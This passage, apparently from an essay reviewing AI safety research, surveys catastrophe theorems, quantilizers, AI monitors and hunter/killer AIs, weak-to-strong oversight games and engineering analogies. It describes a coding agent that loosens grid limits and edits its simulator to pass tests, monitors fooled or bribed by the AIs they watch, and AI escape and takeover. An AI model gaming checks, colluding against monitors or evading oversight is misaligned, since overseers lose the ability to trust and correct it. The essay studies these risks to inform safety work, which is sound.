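*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers "consequentialist" goals, which reward an agent only for the outcome. "Cure cancer" is an example, and it is attractive because the designers don't have to know how to do it.

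The paper defines a catastrophe as an expected result below some safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result an agent can expect if it acts with no information about the world or people's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. The paper assumes this result is much worse because the agent may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

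Their example is a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

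The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences, B, that a goal must contain to avoid catastrophe:

B ≥ D/p

Here p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between the safety threshold, v, and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, u (adjusted upwards for how much that result varies):

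D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

Dividing by p makes sense because telling the agent about one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. The goal also has to cover alternatives, about a billion of them if each has a one in a billion chance of being reachable.

If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and B is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger requirement, millions or billions of terabytes, by suggesting that specifying just one safe outcome could take terabytes. The theorem proves that there is a minimum, but the claim that nobody could meet it depends on estimates of how rare and how hard to reach safe outcomes are.

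The theorem also makes the very strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. In practice, someone who learns that people dislike a blackout in March can guess how they feel about one in April. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But they still treat the groups as independent of one another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also assume that the designers fix the goal in advance and that the agent then maximises it with full knowledge of its environment.

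### Goals that pass a strict test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that researchers have a much better alignment test than any available today. The test guarantees that an agent's values match human values in all but a small fraction β of the possible states of the world. The agent then optimises the world for its own values, making the states it ranks highest increasingly likely as its power grows. The paper calls a set of values catastrophic if this process leads to the worst state by human standards, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

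In their example, an agent controls two railway switches at a junction with two approaching trains. People want both trains to go straight. One turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

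The agent agrees with people about three states out of four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. One of the paper's models of optimisation multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here g is the agent's value for that state and k is the agent's power. If all four states start equally likely, the results are as follows.

| Power (k) | Chance of a crash | Average value to people | Average value if the agent shared human values |
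|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

At low power, the faulty agent is hardly worse than chance. At high power, it almost always causes the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass the test whenever the test permits even one wrong state. A world of twenty on-off switches has more than a million states, and all of them would have to be right to rule this out.

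The result is less bleak if people regard many states as perfect, because the agent has to be wrong about all of those states before it is certain to avoid them. Suppose 30 of 100 states are perfect and people assign at least three different values overall. Then a fully catastrophic agent has to be wrong about at least 31 states. An agent that is wrong about fewer could still do a lot of damage.

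In a continuous world, where states blend into one another, no test of this kind is strict enough. However small the permitted error, a set of values can match human values except for a spike at the worst possible state and still pass the test, because the spike can be made thin enough to go undetected.

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that values everything people value but gives those things different weights. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Whether this would be a disaster depends on how bad the available trade-offs are.

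### Possible failure and likely failure

Cross and colleagues say they have proved that catastrophic goals exist, not that they are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values. They don't consider the goal with the spike a natural one, and they expect the most natural goals to be well aligned if the test is strict.

In the railway example, suppose training gets one of the four states wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent will prefer the crash only if the error falls on the crash (a 1 in 4 chance) and the new value is above 0.9 (a 1 in 10 chance). The overall probability is therefore 1 in 40, even though a catastrophic goal can pass the test.

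In a larger world, strong optimisation can make failure much more likely. Suppose there are a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9 to people, and the agent mistakenly assigns random values between 0 and 1 to 1% of them. About 1,000 of these 10,000 errors will score above 0.9, so an agent that always chooses its highest-ranked state will almost certainly choose one of the errors. If the errors are spread randomly among the states, the result is effectively a random state, which is tolerable if most states are tolerable and disastrous if nearly all of them are deadly.

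Real training errors won't be random. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which makes an isolated spike at the worst state less likely. But this preference might not prevent a system from learning a simple goal that is systematically wrong.

The containment proofs also concern worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none of those Pérez-Acle had identified. But someone who knew the length of the test could write a program that did nothing unsafe until the test was over.

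A misaligned superintelligence might look for tricks like this, so worst-case proofs are more relevant to containing one than to ordinary engineering. But they give no reason to think a superintelligence would be misaligned.

### Agents that don't fully maximise

Much of the danger in these models comes from an agent pursuing an imperfect goal too hard, so one way to avoid it is to build an agent that doesn't. Cross and colleagues recommend looking at quantilizers, a design Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of its options instead of taking the best one.

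In the world with a million states, the top 10% contains 100,000 states. At most 10,000 of them can be errors, so a quantilizer has at most a 10% chance of choosing one, while a maximiser is almost certain to. Choosing from the top half reduces the limit to 2%. But a quantilizer is bad at tasks where success is rare. If only one option in a million would cure a disease, an agent choosing from the top 10% has at best a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The risk of choosing an error also grows as the agent makes more choices, and a competitor may prefer to build a maximiser.

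Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result about limiting an agent's capability. A goal can contain very little information about what people want and still give a better expected result than acting blindly, if the agent pursues it with the right amount of optimisation pressure. This holds as long as the choices that look equally good to an agent acting blindly would not all turn out equally well. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour or stopping its training early. But this is also an existence proof, so developers can't use it to work out how much pressure is right. If they find out by increasing the pressure until something goes wrong, they may not be able to reduce it again.

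They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, so that the designers don't have to get the goal right in advance. The agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could correct it when they saw it do something they disliked. In the grid example, an engineer who noticed the loosened limits could forbid that particular trick. This would make the system safer as long as people noticed each mistake before it became irreversible and the agent kept accepting their corrections.

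## Whether other AIs could monitor or hunt down a dangerous one

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they notice them in time. They may be too slow to watch a system that works much faster than they do, or unable to follow what it is doing, so several researchers have proposed having other AIs watch it and report or block its dangerous actions. Other proposals would have an AI hunt down a rogue AI that has already escaped, or supervise the whole world so that nobody builds one.

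The proposals differ most in how much power they give the monitoring AI. A faulty monitor that can only refuse permission does little damage by itself, but one that can break into other people's computers or run the planet could cause the disaster its builders wanted to prevent.

### An AI to supervise everyone

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most ambitious proposal, the "AI Nanny", in a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and again in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is a point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world very quickly. Goertzel wanted a guardian that would delay it while people worked out how to make it go well.

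His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission, helping to end disease and scarcity, and handing over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

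Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to keep track of this. He also thinks a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a superintelligence that stays friendly while rewriting itself is far harder to build than an AI Nanny. He dislikes the idea of a Nanny but compares it to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary.

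According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. A machine with the powers Goertzel describes would hold a decisive strategic advantage as soon as it was running, so switching it on would be a critical try.

Goertzel answers that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. He may be right, but an AI that never drops its goals will also keep any mistaken ones. He would tell it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. He admits it could misunderstand that instruction too, and says the real question is whether a Nanny would be better than the alternatives.

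He also assumed that designers would write the goals down explicitly. He conceded that the job might be harder with a system that its designers understood poorly, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's developers train their models instead of writing goals into them, and only partly understand the results, so their systems are much closer to the case he thought might be harder.

A later proposal, *Narrow AI Nanny*, argues that Goertzel's Nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. It would replace the Nanny with a worldwide surveillance state that uses narrow AI, systems that each do only limited tasks. This lowers the risk from the monitoring AI but leaves enormous power with the people who operate it.

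### A predictor that can only refuse

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals and would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could be used as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm before a powerful AI agent acts, and the system would block or replace any action that was too risky. It could also look for dangerous behaviour during the agent's training.

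*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a predictor would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. The design differs from ordinary training in two main ways.

The first is how the system treats text. A language model learns to continue what people have written, including people who flatter, scheme or fear death, and it may pick up those traits. The Scientist AI's designers would relabel most text before training, so that a sentence claiming X becomes a record that a certain person claimed X on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why that person made the claim. One possible explanation is that X is true, and people can later ask the predictor directly how likely X is to be true.

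The second is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Predicting a bank run, for example, can start one. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The Scientist AI would train only on data collected beforehand, so influencing events would not earn it any reward. Bengio and colleagues call this property "consequence invariance".

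When the predictor serves as a guardrail, it compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't. If the probability is 1% without an answer and 2% with one, answering doubles it. The system withholds the answer if the increase is above a set limit.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

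The paper defines R by sorting all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

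Bengio and colleagues argue R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together, or a few extremely large errors. They argue C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The theorem also leaves out much of what a guardrail for a superintelligence would face. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to mislead the predictor, agents built on top of it, or groups of interacting predictors. A superintelligence would propose plans unlike anything in the training data, and a hostile one would prefer plans that its monitor misjudged. The theorem therefore addresses whether the monitor would betray people, but not whether a cleverer AI could fool it.

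Bengio's organisation, LawZero, acknowledges most of these limits. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them. It also quotes LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calling the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI, a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. The 2025 proposal was more cautious. It called for more research into whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially with an agent that hides its goals, and suggested that stronger guarantees would probably require constraints on how developers build the agent.

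Bengio also wants the Scientist AI guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That takes a great deal of computing power. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero C$300 million, partly to pay for that computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. For now, LawZero has the more modest aim of building a tool that companies could attach to existing models, The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports.

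### Hunting a rogue AI across networks

A guardrail is no help once the AI has escaped the system that the guardrail protects. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do then. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, the research organisation that published the paper in November 2025. He considers only the extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and threatens people with imminent catastrophe, and only measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

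Two of the three measures he examines don't involve AI. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the computers below. Covering a tenth of the world's land this way might take about 150 explosions. The pulse would also damage power grids, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. The other measure is to shut down the internet worldwide. This would be extremely hard and would disrupt hospitals, banks and food supplies, and at best it would slow the AI down without removing it.

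The third is to fight the rogue AI with other AIs. Vermeer thinks this is likelier to work than the other two, though he calls it highly speculative. One version is a hunter/killer AI, which would spread across networks, find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need at least three things:

1. Cyber capabilities advanced enough to get into new systems and keep running there.
2. The ability to disrupt, contain or destroy an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
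3. Reliable human control, or goals aligned with people's.

Vermeer takes the first ability for granted. A rogue AI that had spread around the world would already have it, so people could presumably build another AI that had it too.

His main worry is that the second and third may be incompatible. A hunter that has to wait for human approval, or keep out of certain systems, will be slower than an opponent with no such rules. If its operators remove the rules so that it can win, they will have released a second powerful AI that nobody controls. They could add a guardrail AI to supervise the hunter, but Vermeer thinks this might also make the hunter too weak to compete.

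More computing power might compensate for the restrictions on the hunter. The rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power from many scattered and defended machines, while governments could give the hunter whole data centres. Suppose the restrictions halve what the hunter achieves with each computer. If its strength grows in proportion to its number of computers, twice as many would make up the difference.

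Vermeer presents this advantage only as a possibility, and it depends on whether capability increases with computing power. The advantage would also shrink or vanish if the rogue AI had taken over large data centres, or had been running in them from the start. Governments would need to prepare the hunter and set aside the data centres before the crisis, because preparing during it would give the rogue AI time to gain resources.

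An AI built to hunt down a dangerous one would also be hard to test, because a realistic opponent would be too dangerous to build and success against weaker opponents might not carry over to a stronger one.

Vermeer's other AI tool is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, rather than look for the AI itself. They would need to get into new machines, and to modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them.

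Ideally the digital vermin would also have a kill switch, so that people could get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional, because the rogue AI might find and use the switch, and because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up later. But without a switch, people could stop the rogue AI and still have self-modifying vermin in computers all over the world. The vermin would also compete for the machines that hospitals and power companies use, and perhaps for those running the hunter AI.

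Vermeer suggests that governments might combine these tools, for example by sending in a hunter and then restricting the internet so that surviving copies can't spread, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and that countries should plan a joint response in advance. Above all, he thinks people have to prevent this situation, though he doesn't judge which way of preventing it is best.

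Other RAND researchers, however, are optimistic that people can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses their paper. Strong defences would have a large advantage over an AI that hunts attackers, since they would work without anyone having to find the attacker and would also protect against people who misuse AI.

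### Knowing whom to fight

People have to know that a rogue AI is responsible before they can send another AI to hunt it down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise about this problem. RAND ran it four times in 2025, with a total of 50 players playing senior officials who advise the US president.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

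The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These options were incompatible, because it would be very hard to prepare for a war with China while asking for its close cooperation.

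The exercise is weak evidence of how hard it would be to identify a real attacker, because the organisers withheld the answer in the first turn. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercise does show how much would depend on identifying the attacker. The players could agree on a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

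Players in all four runs wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

A hunter/killer AI would make the problem of blame worse in one respect, because it would have to break into computers in other countries, including hostile ones. Their governments would see an American program entering their systems during a crisis and might reasonably conclude that the United States was attacking them. The players wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. Using a hunter/killer AI would require a similar channel, probably with an agreement about where the AI could operate.

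### When the monitor is weaker

People may have to rely on a monitor that is less capable than the AI it watches, especially if the only AIs they trust are older ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this would work. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain an opponent called "Houdini".

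They scored both sides with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If E_G is the Guard's rating at a game and E_H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has about a 9% chance.

The researchers rated each model separately on catching deception and on deceiving, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other. They then measured how these ratings rose with the model's general ability, using its score on a public leaderboard. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's.

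| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

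These estimates already include some help from nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that goes well, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing a far stronger AI directly, but all of them have to succeed.

For example, suppose the final AI is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Suppose also that an overseer has a 91% chance of beating an equally capable opponent. The formula then gives these results.

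| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Dividing the gap into four steps more than triples the chance of success, but dividing it further lowers that chance. Even in a game that strongly favours the overseer, the best plan fails two times out of three.

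The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that real ones may not be. If a deceptive AI passes one stage unnoticed, it becomes the trusted overseer at the next, where it could approve other deceptive AIs and so undermine every later check.

Some of their findings are encouraging. In Mafia, Guards improved faster with general ability than their opponents did. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did hardly any better than weaker ones, while Guards kept improving. Backdoor Code was the exception, because Houdinis gained more from ability than Guards did. The more capable Houdinis were better at producing a flaw that worked, but their flaws were no harder to spot. The researchers conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the AI it oversees.

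The percentages deserve little weight. The models date from early 2025 or before and are far behind today's. They were also instructed to deceive or escape, and an AI doing so to further its own goals may behave quite differently. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the escape succeeded, so the result depends partly on the kinds of stories that model tends to write. None of the models was anywhere near superintelligent, so applying the fitted lines to a superintelligence would mean extending them far beyond the data. The study supports the modest conclusion that a trusted but weaker monitor can't be assumed to win, and that its chances depend heavily on the task.

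### When the monitor is just as capable

A more capable monitor would be harder to fool, but people would then need to know that the monitor itself was safe. If they could build a safe AI that capable, they could use it for the original job and would need the AI it was supposed to watch much less. If they added a third AI to watch the second, they would need to know that the third was safe too.

This regress is a strong objection to the AI Nanny and to the hunter/killer AI, either of which could cause a disaster by itself. It is weaker against a monitor that can only block actions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI agent is hostile and a 10% chance that its monitor would let a hostile action through. Disaster requires both, so if the two are independent, the chance is 1%. An imperfect monitor can still be worth having, as long as developers don't treat it as a reason to run a more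 dangerous agent.

The chance that both safeguards fail depends on whether their failures are independent. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 1% × 1% of the time, or 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is about

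0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%,

or about 1 in 900. The pair is roughly eleven times less reliable than it would be with independent failures, although neither safeguard has become any worse on its own.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more safeguards of the same kind does little to prevent it. If the safeguards failed independently, a third would reduce the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If the shared cause defeats all three, the third only reduces the risk from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the rate of shared failures would help much more, reducing the risk to about 1 in 1,700 with only two safeguards.

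AIs share many possible causes of failure. Two copies of a model will have the same blind spots. Models from different companies are less alike, but their developers train them with similar methods on much of the same text, and may hold the same mistaken belief about what their safety tests measure. A hostile AI could search for a weakness that all its monitors share.

This is a good argument for the Scientist AI, even if the system falls well short of what its designers hope for. Its designers want to train it differently from the agents it would monitor, so it should share fewer of their flaws. A somewhat less capable monitor with different flaws could be more useful than a second copy of the best model available.

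### Whether AIs would restrain one another

If there were many powerful AIs with different goals, people might not have to depend on any particular one as a monitor. An AI that wants to keep its own position has a reason to expose a rival's attempt to seize everything. Countries do something similar when they divide power between a parliament, courts and an executive. The AIs wouldn't have to care about people for this to work, as long as they got in one another's way. The arrangement could also survive the failure of several of them.

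Yudkowsky replies in AGI Ruin that rival superintelligences could do better by making a deal. He imagines a world with 20 of them, all wanting different things, and expects them to cooperate and leave humanity out. If two AIs each control 30% of the world's resources and people hold the remaining 40%, the AIs can split the human share and end up with half each. They avoid fighting each other, and neither needs to like the other's goals. He thinks people couldn't join such a deal because they can't reliably understand a superintelligence's code and so can't check its commitments.

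The same reasoning applies to an AI that checks another's work. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI that produces a design secretly wants to make staples, and the AI that checks it secretly wants to make paperclips. The checker could let a dangerous design through in return for a share of the other's gains. Engels and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in their debate game, which assumes that the debaters will oppose each other, although they might work together to deceive the judge.

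Christiano disputes how much this matters in his 2022 response to Yudkowsky. He says realistic plans don't have to rely on AIs having an incentive to be honest, because developers can train a checker by rewarding it for finding real faults in other AIs' proposals, and keep only the versions that do this well. He argues that Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that AIs would cooperate against people and that this kind of training wouldn't produce working checkers. Christiano accuses him of switching between the two claims instead of showing both.

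This kind of training should work well for faults that people can confirm afterwards. But a checker could report ordinary faults for years and still keep quiet about one plot that would give it a share of the world. Developers could stage fake plots and reward checkers for reporting them, but this would help only if the checkers couldn't tell that the plots were fake.

Plotting is also risky for the AIs, because a partner they approach may report the plot. If an AI needs ten monitors to stay silent and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%, when they decide independently, but 80% when they are copies of one model that always decide alike. So ten different monitors protect people far better than ten identical ones, even when each is rather unreliable.

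That advantage would shrink if the AIs could predict who was likely to join, or if they influenced one another. Experiments in 2026 found that cheating can spread among current AI agents. Somebody also has to believe the monitor that reports the plot, and a company might dismiss the warning as a false alarm, particularly if the monitor had raised many before and stopping the AI would be expensive. If the plotters could already carry out a coordinated takeover, an honest warning would come too late to prevent it.

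## How first attempts have gone in engineering and war

Nobody has tried to secure a superintelligence, so people who argue about the first attempt borrow evidence from other fields. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses two lost Mars probes, the fall of France and the Chernobyl disaster to show how careful people fail when they have only one try. More hopeful writers tend to mention the moon landing. Some retellings of these events omit details that affect what we can learn from them about AI.

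### Two Mars probes that nobody could reach

Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, came down safely in July 1976 and was still sending back pictures and weather readings six years later. By then three of its four batteries were losing capacity, so in November 1982 engineers sent it new instructions for charging them. The instructions overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

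*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes the rescue attempt. Engineers used an old simulation program to work out where the antenna was probably pointing, and wrote new software that let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They gave up after four months.

Yudkowsky's account is mostly right, but he describes the antenna as pointing at an orbiter that NASA had switched off two years earlier, when the lander was in fact transmitting directly to Earth. He also leaves out how little protection Viking 1 had left. One of its two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the movable antenna, so a pointing error would cut off communication in both directions. In January 1982 engineers had programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received no command for about two months. This would have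 helped if the last receiver had failed, but the signal would have gone out through the same misdirected antenna.

Yudkowsky concludes that being able to send repairs to a distant machine doesn't make it accessible, because the repair channel can break too. The case supports him on that, but it is poor evidence that first attempts fail, because the first attempt was the landing, which succeeded. A routine change to an ageing system later ended the mission. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a training update that fixed a minor fault but also made the system more likely to resist the next update.

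NASA made a similar mistake 24 years later. In June 2006, an update it sent to the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter wrote antenna data to the wrong place in the craft's memory, according to Scientific American. The error also changed the instructions for the solar panels. In November the craft wrongly registered a jammed panel and turned in a way that left one battery facing the sun. Its software treated the battery's heat as a sign of a full charge and stopped charging, and the power ran out within about half a day.

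Mars Global Surveyor was itself a second attempt. It carried several instruments of the same design as those on Mars Observer, which NASA lost in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In Yudkowsky's account, propellant vapour seeped through a valve during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted, and no test on Earth had exactly reproduced those conditions.

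The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) was less certain. The probe had turned off its transmitter as planned while it pressurised its fuel tanks, so it sent no data during those minutes. The board considered about 60 possible failures and judged the leak most probable, a conclusion it called "supported (but not proven)". In this scenario, the two propellants met while the tanks were being pressurised, before the engine was due to fire.

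After the loss, engineers tested the same kinds of valve in a laboratory and found that one or two grams of oxidiser could have seeped through in 11 months, even if no valve had failed. Burning less than a tenth of a gram would release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the titanium tubing. So a fairly ordinary test could have revealed the danger before launch.

The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) helps to explain why nobody had seen the need. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, seven months before launch, managers postponed this step until the probe approached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft. Valves meant to work for five days near Earth then had to work for 11 months, much of that time in greater cold.

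Mars Observer looks more like an example of managers changing the conditions late, without checking what had depended on the old ones, than an example of conditions that engineers could not fully reproduce on the ground, which is how Yudkowsky treats it. The board criticized the project more generally for relying too much on hardware, software and procedures inherited from Earth-orbiting satellites, and thought NASA's engineers didn't know the probe well enough. In September 1993, for example, they tried several times to turn on a small separate beacon and pick up its signal, with help from radio astronomers in two countries, even though they had already commanded the probe into a safe mode in which the beacon couldn't switch on.

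This makes the loss less inevitable, but it isn't very reassuring, because the engineers knew all the physics they needed and had a test that would have revealed the fault, yet still missed it. An AI company that changes how it uses a model shortly before release could make the same mistake.

### A fortress and a reactor

The Maginot Line, a chain of French forts built mainly in the 1930s, has become the standard example of preparing for the last war. Germany attacked in May 1940, sent its main armoured force through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and defeated France in six weeks.

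The forts did most of what France wanted. They were strongest along the German border and much weaker along the Belgian one, because the French army planned to meet the Germans inside Belgium. It sent many of its best troops there, which left weak divisions behind the Ardennes. French commanders thought the Germans would need a long time to cross the hills and would then have to wait for heavy artillery before crossing the River Meuse. The Germans used dive bombers instead and crossed on the fourth day.

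The French had some warning from a 1938 map exercise in which the attackers reached the Meuse in 60 hours, but the high command discounted the result. Yudkowsky also mentions such war games, which fit his argument that experience of an earlier war can leave people confident and wrong.

By early June the French had learned from their defeat. They defended the rivers Somme and Aisne with strongpoints arranged in depth, which were better at stopping tanks, and they fought much harder. But they had already lost too many soldiers and too much equipment. Learning during a crisis helps if enough people and equipment remain to apply the lessons.

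The French army of 1940 never recovered from its defeat, but France was eventually liberated because powerful allies were still fighting outside it. If a superintelligence overpowered everyone, no allies would be left to rescue them.

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 was not a first attempt, since reactors of its Soviet type, the RBMK, had been producing electricity since 1973. Yudkowsky, who doesn't claim otherwise, uses it as an example of a design that "almost worked", by people who had a written theory of why it was safe.

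The flaw was in the emergency shutdown. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In an RBMK, each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds the shutdown could increase power at the bottom of the core.

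While starting up a reactor in Lithuania in 1983, Soviet engineers noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Designers proposed changes, but nobody had made them at Chernobyl by 1986. The reactor's safety depended on a rule that operators must keep enough rods in the core. The operators didn't know how important this rule was, and their control panel didn't continuously show how close they were to breaking it. During a test at low power, they withdrew nearly all the rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and the shutdown itself probably helped to destroy the reactor.

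After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union modified its other RBMK reactors, and several ran for decades without another such accident. This was possible because the accident left people able to learn from it. For AI, Chernobyl is mostly evidence of how organisations behave when a repair is expensive and they can issue a rule instead. A developer that knows its model misbehaves in some rare situation can retrain the model or tell users to avoid the situation. Telling users works only until somebody breaks the rule without understanding why it was there.

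### Two nuclear calculations

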